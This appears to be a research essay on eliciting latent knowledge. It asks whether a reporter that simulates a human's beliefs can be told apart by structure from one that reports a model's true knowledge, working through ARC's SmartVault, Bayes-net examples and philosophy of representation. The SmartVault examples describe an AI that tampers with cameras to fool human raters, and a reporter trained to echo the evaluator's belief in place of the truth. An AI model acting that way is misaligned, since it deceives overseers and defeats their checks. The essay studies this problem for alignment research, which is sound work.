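# Whether a human simulator's internal model of a human also mirrors the structure of the world

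## What are the two kinds of reporter, and how might structure tell them apart?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI model to answer questions about the world from the information in its internal states, including information that the people asking cannot check. The standard statement of the problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI alignment research organisation. It describes two ways in which a model could learn to answer. The model could convert its own picture of the situation into human terms, or it could work out what a human would believe and give that as the answer. The two methods give the same answers as long as the human is right. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on preparing language models for stronger oversight, still introduces ELK through this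 distinction.

One suggestion is to tell the two reporters apart by looking inside the model and checking whether the states used to produce an answer share the structure of the world. Whether this can work depends on how closely a model of a person's beliefs shares that structure too.

### The SmartVault

In ARC's example, a building called the SmartVault holds a diamond. The building has so many sensors and actuators, in such complicated combinations, that its owner cannot operate it, so an AI system does. The system's core is a trained model called the predictor, which takes in some video from a camera in the vault and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. The system searches over many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video a human would rate highly.

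Some of these sequences protect the diamond. Others only make the video look right, for instance by leaving a fake on the pedestal or putting a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. A person who sees only the video will rate both kinds equally highly. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because a search over complicated enough plans may find one that defeats every camera.

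The predictor's internal states must still contain some information about the tampering. To correctly predict that the screen will show a diamond when the pedestal is actually empty, the model has to account for whatever produces that image. ARC therefore proposes adding a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions in human language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

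To train a reporter, people need questions they can already answer. In the simplest scheme, a weak AI runs the vault, so human labellers can follow everything that happens, including any clumsy attempts at tampering. They write down the answers, and training pushes the reporter to match them. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI runs the vault and nobody can follow events from the video.

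### Bayes nets

To specify what a reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a table giving the probability of its values for each setting of the nodes that point to it. Together, the tables fix a probability for every combination of values of the variables.

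Pearl (2011), in *Bayesian Networks*, uses an example with five variables. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and sprinkler affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. The probability of any full combination is a product with one factor per node:

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

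The upright bar means "given". We can also use this product to calculate against the direction of the arrows, for example to find how likely rain is once someone has seen a wet pavement. Such calculations are called inference, and they can take a lot of computation in large nets.

Pearl stresses that such a net models the environment, whereas many other schemes model the process of reasoning. A change in the environment's mechanisms corresponds to a change in the diagram. To represent a broken sprinkler, for example, one deletes only the arrows that touch the sprinkler node.

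The predictor's net in the SmartVault has one node for the opening part of the video, one for the actions under consideration, and one for the video that follows. Between them are nodes for everything else, from whether the diamond is present to the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor sets the nodes for the opening video and the actions to their actual values, infers probabilities for all the others, and outputs its result for the video that follows.

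Christiano and colleagues grant that no real neural network is this tidy. They consider such a predictor anyway because they want a training method that works in every case they can think of, and this case is possible. They also expect messier predictors to do something like Bayes-net inference at least some of the time.

### What each reporter computes

The observer, the human whose answers train the reporter, sees both parts of the video and the action sequence. The observer uses these to infer values for the nodes in their own net, then reads the answer from the nodes relevant to the question.

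A direct translator starts from everything the predictor has inferred and computes the value of each node in the observer's net as a function of the predictor's nodes. Christiano and colleagues give the location of the diamond as an example. The observer's node might have the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a separate node for what is at each point in space. The translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the observer's node to the place that contains it. Such a difference between the predictor's concepts and the human's is called an ontology mismatch. This one is easy to resolve, but others may not be.

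A human simulator takes much less from the predictor: the first part of the video, the action sequence and the predicted second part. It runs the observer's inference on these to get the beliefs the observer would form after watching. Then it reads off the answer as the direct translator does.

Let z be everything the predictor has inferred, and let x be the part of z that the observer would see. Let T be the translation of z into the observer's nodes, B the observer's inference from x, and q the rule that reads an answer off those nodes. The direct translator outputs q(T(z)), and the human simulator outputs q(B(x)).

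An example with made-up numbers shows how the two reporters can give different answers. Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.9 that the diamond is safe, and expects the camera to show a diamond 99% of the time if it is safe and 1% of the time if it is not. The video shows a diamond. By Bayes' rule, the observer's probability rises to (0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01), or about 0.999, so a human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. But the predictor's net assigns a probability of 0.98 to the diamond being in a thief's bag, with a picture of it in front of the lens, so a direct translator answers that the diamond is gone. A contrast case is a situation like this one, in which the truth differs from what the observer believes.

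If the labellers make no mistakes, no training example distinguishes the two reporters, because the observer's belief is always correct and q(T(z)) and q(B(x)) both equal the label. Training usually uses gradient descent, which adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a measure of how far the reporter's answers fall from the labels. Both reporters have the same loss on these examples, and adding more examples of the same kind would not change that. Christiano and colleagues conclude that it is not obvious which of the two gradient descent would find.

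Mistakes by the labellers would make a direct translator even harder to obtain, since a human simulator reproduces the mistakes while a direct translator is penalised for answering correctly. ARC sets this problem aside because it sees several plausible ways to remove errors from the training set, and thinks a direct translator is hard enough to obtain even when all the labels are correct.

People want a reporter to answer directly from the predictor's representation of the fact in question, rather than from a prediction of what an observer would think. Correct answers on the training set are no evidence that a reporter does this, because a human simulator gives them too.

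### Structural resemblance

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC told entrants that better data alone would probably not be enough, and that a successful method would probably need a loss term that depends on the model's structure as well as its behaviour. ARC did not specify which feature of the structure to use.

Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot define the functions that make up the translation T, or say why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the human's net both predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way. Translation would then go from the predictor's net to reality, and from reality to the human's net. If that is right, a tester who wants to know whether an answer is direct should look for the correspondence between internal states and the world. Philosophers have a detailed account of one such correspondence, structural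 resemblance.

A street map resembles a city in the relations between its parts, though not in its materials. If the cathedral stands between the station and the river, its mark on the map lies between the mark for the station and the line for the river. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, points out that people use these relations as well as looking up which dot stands for which place. A traveller going from Paris to Berlin with a map of Europe uses the distances and connections between dots to work out those between cities.

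A structure is a set of objects together with some relations among them. The objects can be made of anything. A homomorphism from one structure to another is a function f that assigns each object in the first an object in the second. It preserves the relations, so whenever a relation R holds between a and b, the corresponding relation S holds between f(a) and f(b). It may map several objects to the same one. An isomorphism is a stricter kind of homomorphism that pairs the objects one to one with none left over, and R holds between a and b exactly when S holds between f(a) and f(b).

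Three landmarks on an east–west street are isomorphic to their three marks on a map with respect to order, since one mark is to the left of another exactly when its landmark is further west. A homomorphism can fall short of this by preserving order in only one direction. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, imagines a thermometer whose column rises from 0 to 100 centimetres in one-centimetre steps as the temperature rises from 0 °C to 100 °C. The mapping from temperature to height preserves order because a warmer temperature never gives a lower column. But there are only 101 heights for infinitely many temperatures, so many temperatures share a height. The column is equally high at 23.2 °C and 23.7 °C, for example, so nobody can tell from the height which is warmer.

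The direct translator also merges different locations of the diamond, because it describes every point inside the building as "inside the SmartVault". A test that required an isomorphism between the world and human-level answers would fail honest reporters too, so a homomorphism is the more sensible standard.

The philosopher Chris Swoyer made this kind of matching central to the theory of representation. In Swoyer's definition, as quoted by Maley, the pattern of relations among the parts of a thing reappears among the parts of its representation. This allows what Swoyer calls surrogative reasoning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) explains as reasoning with a representation to reach claims about the thing it represents. For example, someone who measures four centimetres between two places on a 1:25,000 map can conclude that they are a kilometre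 apart without visiting either. But if diners agree that a salt shaker stands for Madagascar, they can't learn about the island by studying the shaker, because their agreement doesn't tie relations in the shaker to relations on the island.

Surrogative reasoning also fairly describes what a good predictor does. The system tests an action on the predictor's net instead of on the vault, and the result holds for the vault to the extent that the net's dependencies match the real ones.

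### The proposed test

A direct reporter's answers should depend on internal states organised like the world, and a human simulator's on states organised like a person's beliefs. In the structural test, a tester would trace which states an answer depends on, work out how those states relate to one another, and compare the pattern with both structures.

The word "rest" matters here. Both reporters read from the same predictor, and the predictor needs world-like states to forecast the video whichever reporter sits on top of it. Finding a good map of the vault somewhere in the network therefore leaves the question open. The map has to be what the answer depends on. Artiga makes a similar demand of structural representations in general: a match counts only if the system succeeds at its task because of it. (How much a match can establish even then is a matter of dispute among philosophers.)

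The test is attractive because nobody has to know the right answer in a contrast case, where labels are unavailable. There is also some reason to expect a difference in structure. When a picture is placed in front of the lens, the diamond's position no longer affects the video, and states organised like the vault would reflect that break. An observer who suspects nothing would still believe that the video depends on the diamond.

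The observer's beliefs are also about the vault, so structure may not tell the two reporters apart. The observer thinks that thieves carry diamonds away, that a diamond cannot be in two places at once, and that a working camera shows what is in front of it. The observer even has a concept of camera tampering, but considers it unlikely. A belief model, the part of a system that represents what the observer believes about the world, has to contain all of this to reproduce the observer's answers. Its state for "the observer thinks the diamond is on the pedestal" will be related to its state for "the observer thinks a thief got in" much as the diamond itself is related to the thief. ARC's own set-up has the same overlap, since the predictor's net and the human's net both reflect one underlying reality. So a tester who traces an answer back to states arranged like a diamond, a thief and a camera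 may have found either the predictor's model of the vault or its model of the observer's beliefs about the vault.

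## Why would a model of someone's beliefs share the structure of the world?

A belief model reproduces the observer's beliefs, and those beliefs are about the vault. If the observer is right about some relations in the vault, and the model preserves the relations among the observer's beliefs, then the model also resembles the vault in those respects, even if nobody intended it to.

### Two resemblances in a row

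Let f assign to each thing in the world the observer's representation of it, and let g assign to each of those representations the state that stands for it in the belief model. Suppose both are homomorphisms, with f carrying a relation R in the world over to a relation S among the representations, and g carrying S over to a relation U among the states of the belief model. Then:

R(a, b) ⟹ S(f(a), f(b)) ⟹ U(g(f(a)), g(f(b)))

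So the combined mapping from the world to the belief model is also a homomorphism. This argument doesn't depend on any properties of minds or networks, and it applies equally to a photocopy of a street map.

The argument requires S to be the same relation in both steps. If an observer is right about the order of the rooms and the order of the night's events, but the belief model reproduces only the order of the rooms, then the model shares only that order with the world. The argument also covers only things the observer represents. If the observer has never thought about the wiring in the walls, f assigns nothing to it.

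The step from the world to an observer's beliefs loses detail, and so does the step from those beliefs to a model of them. Suppose a thief is somewhere in a corridor with twelve numbered floor tiles, and the observer thinks only of the entrance (tiles 1 to 4), the middle (5 to 8) and the vault end (9 to 12). The belief model has just two states, "at the entrance" and "further in". Both keep the tiles in order, since neither places a higher-numbered tile nearer the entrance than a lower-numbered one. But of the 66 pairs of tiles, the observer's beliefs distinguish 48 and the belief model 32. A model of the observer's beliefs cannot distinguish two tiles that the beliefs themselves treat as the same.

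In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues work out a richer case, the Game of Life, which is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and all other cells are dead at the next step. The predictor tracks individual cells. The human observers see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid, and they think in terms of objects, such as a "D", which has size five and moves diagonally. An observer who believes there is a D at (4, 10) at step 30 expects to find it at (5, 11) at step 34. In the grid, a certain pattern of five cells reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. The relation "turns into, four steps later" therefore holds for objects as well as cells, and a human simulator that runs the observer's inference will have it too. The observer's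 model matches the grid less closely when objects collide. The rules for cells determine exactly what happens, but the observer has only a catch-all category, "active", and rough odds, such as a 2% chance per step that an active region emits a D.

Most of the resemblance remains in a contrast case, even though the observer is wrong. When a picture in front of the lens fools the observer, the observer's belief about where the diamond is no longer varies with its actual location. But the observer still believes that the pedestal and the thief's bag are different places, and that a diamond in the bag would leave the building with the thief. The relations among the observer's beliefs are as accurate as before, although one belief has the wrong value. A tester who compares how states are organised, and ignores their current values, would find almost the same match as in an ordinary case.

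Honest answers also depend on this resemblance. Christiano and colleagues picture direct translation as going from the predictor's net to reality, and then from reality to the human's net. The second step is f, and without it a direct translator would have nothing to translate into. A human simulator fills in the same human net, so it can inherit the resemblance if there is one. The first premise of the composition argument therefore holds whenever ELK has a solution of this kind. Christiano and colleagues think a better philosophical understanding of how the two nets correspond to reality is one possible approach to ELK, though they are unsure whether it is necessary.

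### Reports of beliefs and pictures of pictures

Philosophers of language have noticed a similar overlap in sentences that report beliefs. In *Metarepresentations* (2000), a collection edited by Sperber, François Recanati gives the example of Bob saying that, according to Tom, the moon is made of green cheese. Bob's sentence is about Tom, but it contains Tom's claim about the moon, and nobody can understand the sentence without thinking of the moon as made of green cheese.

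Under Recanati's Principle of Iconicity, a report of a belief contains the believed proposition as part of its own content, not just the words for it. The evidence is that one cannot entertain the thought that John believes grass is green without entertaining the thought that grass is green. (To entertain a thought is to grasp it, whether or not one accepts it.) Recanati thinks that a representation of a representation of x is about x as well as about the representation, contrary to what philosophy students usually learn.

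Other philosophers have good reason to disagree. "Grass is green" and "snow is white" are both true, yet John may believe one and not the other, so the words after "believes that" don't work as they normally do. Frege concluded that a sentence refers to its content in this position and to its truth value elsewhere. Quine went further and compared such sentences to quotations, which he treated as single signs whose parts have no meaning of their own. For example, replacing "Cicero" with "Tully" makes "'Cicero' has six letters" false, although both names belong to the same man. Recanati holds that the words in a belief report keep their ordinary meaning, but this requires him to assume that propositions have parts.

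Even if Recanati is right about sentences, some reports are exceptions. "Tom stated Leibniz's Law" names what Tom stated without spelling it out, and one can understand the sentence without knowing what the law is. "Tom stated that identical objects have all their properties in common" does spell it out. A belief model could represent beliefs in either way. It might have a state that means "the observer believes the diamond is safe" only as a label, just as the words "Leibniz's Law" label the law. Because that state would have no separate parts for the diamond and for safety, it would have no internal structure that could resemble anything.

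The moon example also shows that iconicity supports only the part of the composition argument that g covers. Bob's report and Tom's belief share a false picture of the moon. Iconicity is a reason to expect a model of Tom's beliefs to resemble those beliefs, but not a reason to expect the beliefs to resemble the world, which depends on Tom.

Pictures may be a better analogy for a network than sentences, because a picture can lose detail gradually. Kulvicki (2014), in *Images, Generally Speaking*, uses the example of a colour photograph of an art installation. Removing the hues leaves a greyscale photograph of the same installation, blurring it leaves one that shows less detail in fine shapes, and cropping it leaves a photograph of part of the scene. Kulvicki's slogan is "Parts of images are images of parts." But when Kulvicki blurs or randomly crops text, the inscription in an engraving by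 Dürer, the result is nonsense. Kulvicki also counts graphs of temperature over time as images, although nothing in a graph is hot, so the states of a network could in principle count as well. If they do, a belief model that lacks some of the vault's detail is still a coarser map of the vault, but if the belief model is more like text, losing that detail may leave no map at all.

Kulvicki also describes some systems of representation as transparent, according to Atencia-Linares's (2014) review of Kulvicki's book *Images*. In a transparent system, an accurate picture of another picture in that system is identical to the original in every feature that matters to what the original depicts. For instance, a sharp, well-framed photograph of a photograph of a diamond has the same pattern of colours as the first photograph. Weather radar isn't transparent, because pointing a radar at a radar image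 doesn't reproduce the image.

Atencia-Linares replies that caricatures are pictures, yet a caricature of a caricature would exaggerate features that are already exaggerated. *Depictive Structure?*, a paper on definitions of depiction, argues that transparency and Kulvicki's three other conditions are not enough to make something a picture. Neither objection affects photographs of photographs, so the strong form of overlap occurs there. But a belief model would have this overlap only if the network represented beliefs in the same way as it represents facts, without systematically distorting them as a caricature does.

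A picture of a picture can also leave out the inner scene altogether. *Depicting Depictions*, a paper on how a painting can depict another painting, begins with Willem van Haecht's view of a picture gallery. A viewer can make out the scenes in many of the gallery's paintings. A few in a corner face away, so the viewer recognises them as paintings but cannot tell what they depict, much as the report that only names Leibniz's Law does not state the law.

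The same paper compares pictures and mirrors that appear inside paintings. Both show a second scene within the main one, but the viewer takes only the picture to depict its scene. To show a picture as a picture, a painting has to present the inner scene as belonging to that picture. Similarly, a model of someone's beliefs has to attribute its contents to the observer, which a model of the vault does not do. This attribution need not change any relation within the scene, so a tester who checks only the relations among the diamond, thief and camera could easily miss it.

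### A working model of belief attribution

We can inspect a program that attributes beliefs successfully to see where it uses the structure of the world. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such program, LaBToM. It tracks a player in a maze who wants one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and the keys may be inside boxes. The program is not given which gem the player wants or what the player thinks is in the boxes, so it has to infer both from the player's movements.

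LaBToM represents a belief as a list of possible states of the maze with a weight on each. If a blue key is in one of three boxes, there are three possible states. The program divides the total weight into three equal units and enumerates every way of distributing them over the states, which gives ten possible beliefs, from certainty about one box to equal weight on all three. When the player opens a box and finds it empty, LaBToM sets the weight of every state with a key in that box to zero.

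The program then needs to know how a player with a given belief would act. For each state on the list, it finds the shortest path to the gem as if the maze were really in that state, and it averages the costs:

cost(b, a) = w₁ × cost(s₁, a) + w₂ × cost(s₂, a) + …

Here b is the belief, a is the action, and w₁ is the weight the belief gives to state s₁. LaBToM assumes that players usually choose actions with a low average cost. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from the player's movements, how probable each combination of goal, belief and actual maze state is.

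In one maze, the player starts by walking away from box 3. People who watched this thought it fairly likely that the player believed box 3 was empty, and LaBToM's estimate was similar. When the player then found box 2 empty and turned back towards box 3, both estimates fell. Either conclusion requires information about where the boxes are and how long it takes to reach them.

LaBToM uses the structure of the maze in several places. It represents the player's beliefs as weights on possible states of the maze, which it describes in the same terms as the real state. The real state determines what the player sees, and so how the player's beliefs change. LaBToM also uses the maze's layout to calculate paths for every state that the player thinks possible. If a belief had all its weight on the real state, LaBToM's representation of it would be a correct description of the maze.

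To test LaBToM, Ying and colleagues had 42 people write sentences about the player's beliefs in 20 scenarios. Two other groups, of 94 and 104 people, rated how likely a selection of these sentences was to be true. LaBToM's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average human ratings. The correlation was only 0.10 for a version in which the player already knew where all the keys were, and 0.40 for a version in which the player could not plan to fetch keys and just tried to get physically closer to the gem. So a belief model needs to include the maze, but a copy of the maze alone is very poor at predicting what people think the player believes.

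The figure of 0.76 is a little high because Ying and colleagues tuned the program on the same ratings. For instance, they adjusted how probable something has to seem before LaBToM counts it as a belief. They report that the full program still beat the reduced versions when they gave it the least favourable settings.

They also put the maze into LaBToM by hand. Its success is good evidence that one can build a belief model on top of a world model, but weak evidence that training would produce that structure. A human simulator also has an easier task. It works forward from what the observer sees to what the observer believes, whereas LaBToM works backward from actions. The simulator needs something like LaBToM's rule for updating beliefs, but it could do without the path calculations, so it might model less of the world.

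### Theorems about agents and models

A few theorems seem to imply that any competent system must contain a model of its surroundings. If one of them applied to human simulators, a simulator's model of a person's beliefs would have to share some of the world's structure.

The cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved the oldest of these theorems in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together produce an outcome. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that its entropy is as low as possible. Conant and Ashby showed that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state. In their title, "model" means only this function from states to responses. The function can assign the same response to any number of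 states, and the proof doesn't use the relations among states.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, criticised the theorem on these grounds in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), and added that a regulator that already observes the system's full state does not need to model it. In Wentworth's replacement, the regulator receives only some data about the system and has to store a summary of it before learning which of many goals to pursue. If the goals are varied enough, an optimal regulator's summary has to preserve the full probability distribution over the system's states, given the data.

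For a human simulator, the "system" is the observer. Conant and Ashby's theorem then implies only that the simulator's answers should be a function of the observer's, which was never in doubt. Wentworth's version implies more if the simulator processes the video before it receives the question, because it would then have to store any of the observer's beliefs that might be needed to answer a question. But a reporter that receives the question and the video together doesn't need to store all this. Wentworth's theorem also doesn't determine how the stored information is arranged.

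Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent's choices reveal its environment's transition probabilities if the agent does nearly as well as possible at every goal in a large class, including goals with many steps. Transition probabilities are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each next state. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

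The proof shows how to extract these probabilities from an agent's choices. Suppose an action has a 30% chance of opening a door, and the agent must choose between two goals for 100 attempts: the door opens more than k times, or it opens at most k times. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high, switching at around 30, so the switching point gives an estimate of the probability. The estimate becomes more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent gets closer to optimal. Agents that are competent only at one-step goals need not reveal these probabilities.

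The extraction uses only the agent's choices. So if an observer is competent in this sense, anything that reproduces all the observer's choices will yield the same transition probabilities, including a human simulator that covered all those goals. Such a simulator would have to contain the information about the world, but not necessarily as states arranged like the world, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent works internally. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state, whereas the SmartVault's observer sees only a video.

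Wentworth and David Lorell ask a question closer to translation in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents that predict the same observations equally well but may explain them with different hidden variables, and ask when a variable in one agent's model must be a function of the variables in the other's. Their two conditions are that different parts of the observations are independent once the variable is known, and that each part is enough on its own to work out the variable. They show that the result holds approximately if the conditions do.

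A coin with an unknown bias comes close to meeting both conditions. Given the bias, two long runs of tosses are independent, and either run is enough to estimate the bias well. Anyone who can explain why the two runs have similar proportions of heads must have the bias in their model in some form. Similarly, if ten working cameras film the pedestal, the presence of the diamond explains why their footage agrees, and any one camera is enough to show whether it is there. We should then expect both the predictor's net and the observer's to have a variable for the diamond. If someone has tampered with all ten cameras, the second condition fails because no one can tell from the footage whether the diamond is there. The two agents may also stop making the same predictions, because one of them expects the tampering. The theorem is a good reason to expect shared concepts in ordinary cases, where the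 observer learned them, but it doesn't guarantee them in contrast cases.

### The observer as part of the world

The two models would also overlap, even if beliefs didn't resemble the facts, because observers are part of the world that the predictor models. When a guard walks past the pedestal in the video, the predictor will forecast the guard's next move better if it accounts for what the guard believes about the diamond. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues assume that a predictor needs a good model of human behaviour anyway. They think a human simulator could reuse that model, and that this seems almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter train together. They call this weight-sharing (weights are the numbers in a network that training adjusts).

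LaBToM's belief model contains a model of the maze. A predictor's model of the vault can also contain a model of the guard's beliefs. A state that represents "the guard thinks the diamond is safe" would then be part of the predictor's accurate model of the world, because the guard does think so. Proving that an answer came from the predictor's model of the world would therefore not show that the answer was direct, since it could still report the guard's belief rather than the diamond's actual state.

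Weight-sharing is not ARC's main concern. Christiano and colleagues point out that if a training method stopped the reporter from reusing the predictor's model of humans, the reporter could still learn its own, which might still be simpler than translating directly. They expect the two kinds of human simulator to behave alike in most other ways. They also doubt that having humans inside the predictor would make ELK easier, since a human simulator accounts for how those humans answer questions just as well as a direct translator does.

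In discussing interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, Christiano and colleagues consider a neuron that stands for "the human thinks there is a diamond". They suggest that a tester might rule it out as the neuron for the diamond itself by looking at its relations to other neurons. By the composition argument, its relation to "the human thinks there is a thief" would be useless for this, because it would mirror the diamond's relation to the thief. A better clue would be a relation that the diamond doesn't have, such as a dependence on what the human can see.

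### When the overlap fails

A human simulator need not resemble the world. It could be a table with its rows in random order, where each row lists the observer's answers to every question for one possible input. This simulator would reproduce the observer perfectly, but where and how it stores an answer wouldn't correspond to any relation in the vault. The answers in each row are consistent with each other. No row has "yes" for both "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" and "Does a thief have it?", so someone who asked enough questions could reconstruct the observer's picture of the vault. But the table works by looking up rows, and would work equally well if the answers were nonsense. It therefore has no exploited structure, meaning no resemblance on which its success depends.

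Such a table is practical only for very small inputs. If the observer saw twenty yes-or-no features, the table would need 2²⁰ rows, or about a million. Christiano and colleagues mention 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible videos, too many to store a row for each. A trained network has to compress the observer's answers, and the relations among the observer's beliefs are an obvious regularity it could use.

Suppose every question is a variant of "Is the diamond safe?", and the observer says yes whenever a diamond is visible on the screen. A simulator could then get by with a detector for diamonds on screens, and have no states for thieves, bags or exits. This exception seems more realistic than the table, but it becomes less plausible as the questions get more varied, because the same detector can't also answer questions about who took the diamond and which way they went.

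The overlap can also fail when the observer is badly wrong, depending on what they are wrong about. Someone who swaps east and west is wrong about the direction of every landmark on a street, but their beliefs are still isomorphic to the street, with "further west" in their mind corresponding to "further east" outside. A model of their beliefs would resemble the street as closely as a model of the beliefs of someone who had the directions right.

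A model of someone's beliefs will differ in structure from the world when the person is mistaken about how things depend on one another. An observer who thinks that alarms attract thieves has a dependence in their net that the world lacks, and a good belief model will copy it. Even then, other relations in the model may still match the world. Astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the universe predicted fairly well, for centuries, where and when each planet would appear in the sky, though they were wrong about which bodies go round which. A model of their beliefs would have inherited both the accurate predictions and the mistaken orbits.

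In ELK, the observer's answers are the training labels, and ARC assumes that these are correct, so the observer can't be wrong about everything. But that assumption covers only situations like the ones in training, where a weak AI is in charge. A stronger AI may protect or steal the diamond by mechanisms that no observer has thought of. The observer may then be wrong both about where the diamond is and about how the parts of the vault affect one another. A model of the observer's beliefs would then inherit less of the vault's structure.

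## How large is the overlap in cases small enough to calculate?

A looping camera can fool even an observer who understands the vault perfectly. In this example with made-up numbers, the diamond is in the vault with probability 0.9 and, independently, the camera is looping old footage of the diamond with probability 0.01. The screen shows a diamond if the diamond is there or the camera is looping, and an empty pedestal otherwise. A Bayes net for this vault has three nodes, with arrows from the diamond and the camera to the screen.

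Suppose the observer's net has the same nodes, arrows and probabilities as the vault's, so the two are isomorphic. The screen shows a diamond with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901. When it does, the observer's probability that the diamond is there rises to 0.9 / 0.901, or about 0.999, and when the pedestal looks empty, that probability falls to zero. The human simulator therefore answers "safe" whenever the screen shows a diamond. Suppose also that the predictor always infers the vault's true state, so the direct translator is always right.

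The vault has four possible states. The last three columns of the table give their probabilities in three versions of the example, which differ only in when the camera loops.

| Diamond | Camera | Screen | Translator | Simulator | Loops 1% of the time | Loops 50% of the time | Loops exactly when the diamond is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| there | normal | diamond | safe | safe | 0.891 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
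| there | looping | diamond | safe | safe | 0.009 | 0.45 | 0 |
| gone | normal | empty | gone | gone | 0.099 | 0.05 | 0 |
| gone | looping | diamond | gone | safe | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The reporters disagree only in the bottom row. With 1% looping, they agree 99.9% of the time. To find the correlation between their answers, count "safe" as 1 and "gone" as 0:

(0.9 − 0.9 × 0.901) / √(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.901 × 0.099) ≈ 0.994

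A correlation of 1 means that the answers always match. With 50% looping, agreement falls only to 95%, but the correlation falls to about 0.69.

In the third version, a thief loops the camera whenever they take the diamond, so the screen always shows a diamond. The simulator therefore always answers "safe", and it agrees with the translator 90% of the time only because that is how often the diamond is there. The correlation between their answers is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by the variation in each reporter's answers, and the simulator's answers don't vary.

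The observer can know all of this. An observer who knows that the camera loops half the time still gives a probability of 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.95, that a diamond on the screen is real. An observer who knows the thief's habits gives 0.9. Both answer "safe", so the observer's net can match the vault's net exactly in all three versions, even though the correlation goes from nearly 1 to undefined.

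### What the tester samples

The two reporters follow the same rules in every version, so their rate of agreement, 1 − P(diamond gone and camera looping), depends only on how often the bottom row comes up. A tester who samples the four states equally often will measure 75% agreement. A tester who samples only contrast cases will measure 0%, and one who never samples them will measure 100%. An overlap score therefore can't be interpreted without a description of the situations sampled.

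The score also depends on the question. Suppose the tester asks whether the camera is looping. If it loops 1% of the time, the observer always says no, because even when the screen shows a diamond, the probability of looping is only 0.01 / 0.901, or about 0.011. The simulator is then right 99% of the time but never detects a loop. If the camera loops 50% of the time, an observer who knows this rate says yes whenever the screen shows a diamond, because the probability of looping is then 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53. At this rate, the reporters agree only 55% of the time about the camera, compared with 95% about the diamond.

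Comparing particular states avoids the need to choose a sample. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds that look the same on camera. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, but a direct translator can tell them apart. The top and bottom rows of the table are such a pair. One pair, however rare, is enough to distinguish the reporters, but the tester has to know what happened in a case that would fool an observer.

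*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about samples that leave such cases out. It represents the environment as a diagram of causes, and treats a change such as more frequent looping as a change in the probabilities at a node. An evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. If that guess is right in every training situation but wrong in some other situation, a training method may produce an agent that gives the evaluator's best guess instead of its own, unless the method has some way of choosing among agents that all do perfectly in training. In the vault, this would apply to any training set without the bottom row. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this outcome is.

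A stronger result holds if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, because every optimal agent then copies them. With 1% looping, an observer who labels what the screen shows will be wrong once in a thousand cases. A real training process might not be sensitive to such a small difference, but the theorem applies to exactly optimal agents.

### Strange correlations

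In the next example, from an appendix by Christiano and colleagues, the observer has a false belief about how the SmartVault works. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. For a certain range of inputs, the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

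Some action sequences have a feature, X, that looks harmless, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. This can corrupt nearby memory, which is a first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor accounts for this and gives tampering a 49% chance when X is present. The observer can see X but doesn't understand its significance, so still gives tampering a 1% chance. Both give the SmartVault a 1% chance of stopping the robber. Given X, the predictor's probability that the diamond will look safe is therefore about 50%, and the observer's is 2%.

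The direct translator reports the predictor's probabilities, under which tampering and a successful defence are independent. It gives a 49% chance of tampering, a 1% chance that the diamond is safe, and about a 0.5% chance of both.

The human simulator takes only the video from the predictor. In half the cases with X, the video shows an untouched diamond, and the observer concludes that either the defence worked or someone tampered with the camera. The observer thinks these are equally likely, at about 50% each, with only a 0.5% chance of both. In the other half of cases the diamond visibly disappears, so neither happened. Averaging over the two halves gives:

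P(tampering | X) = 0.5 × 50% = 25%

P(diamond safe | X) = 0.5 × 50% = 25%

P(both | X) = 0.5 × 0.5% = 0.25%

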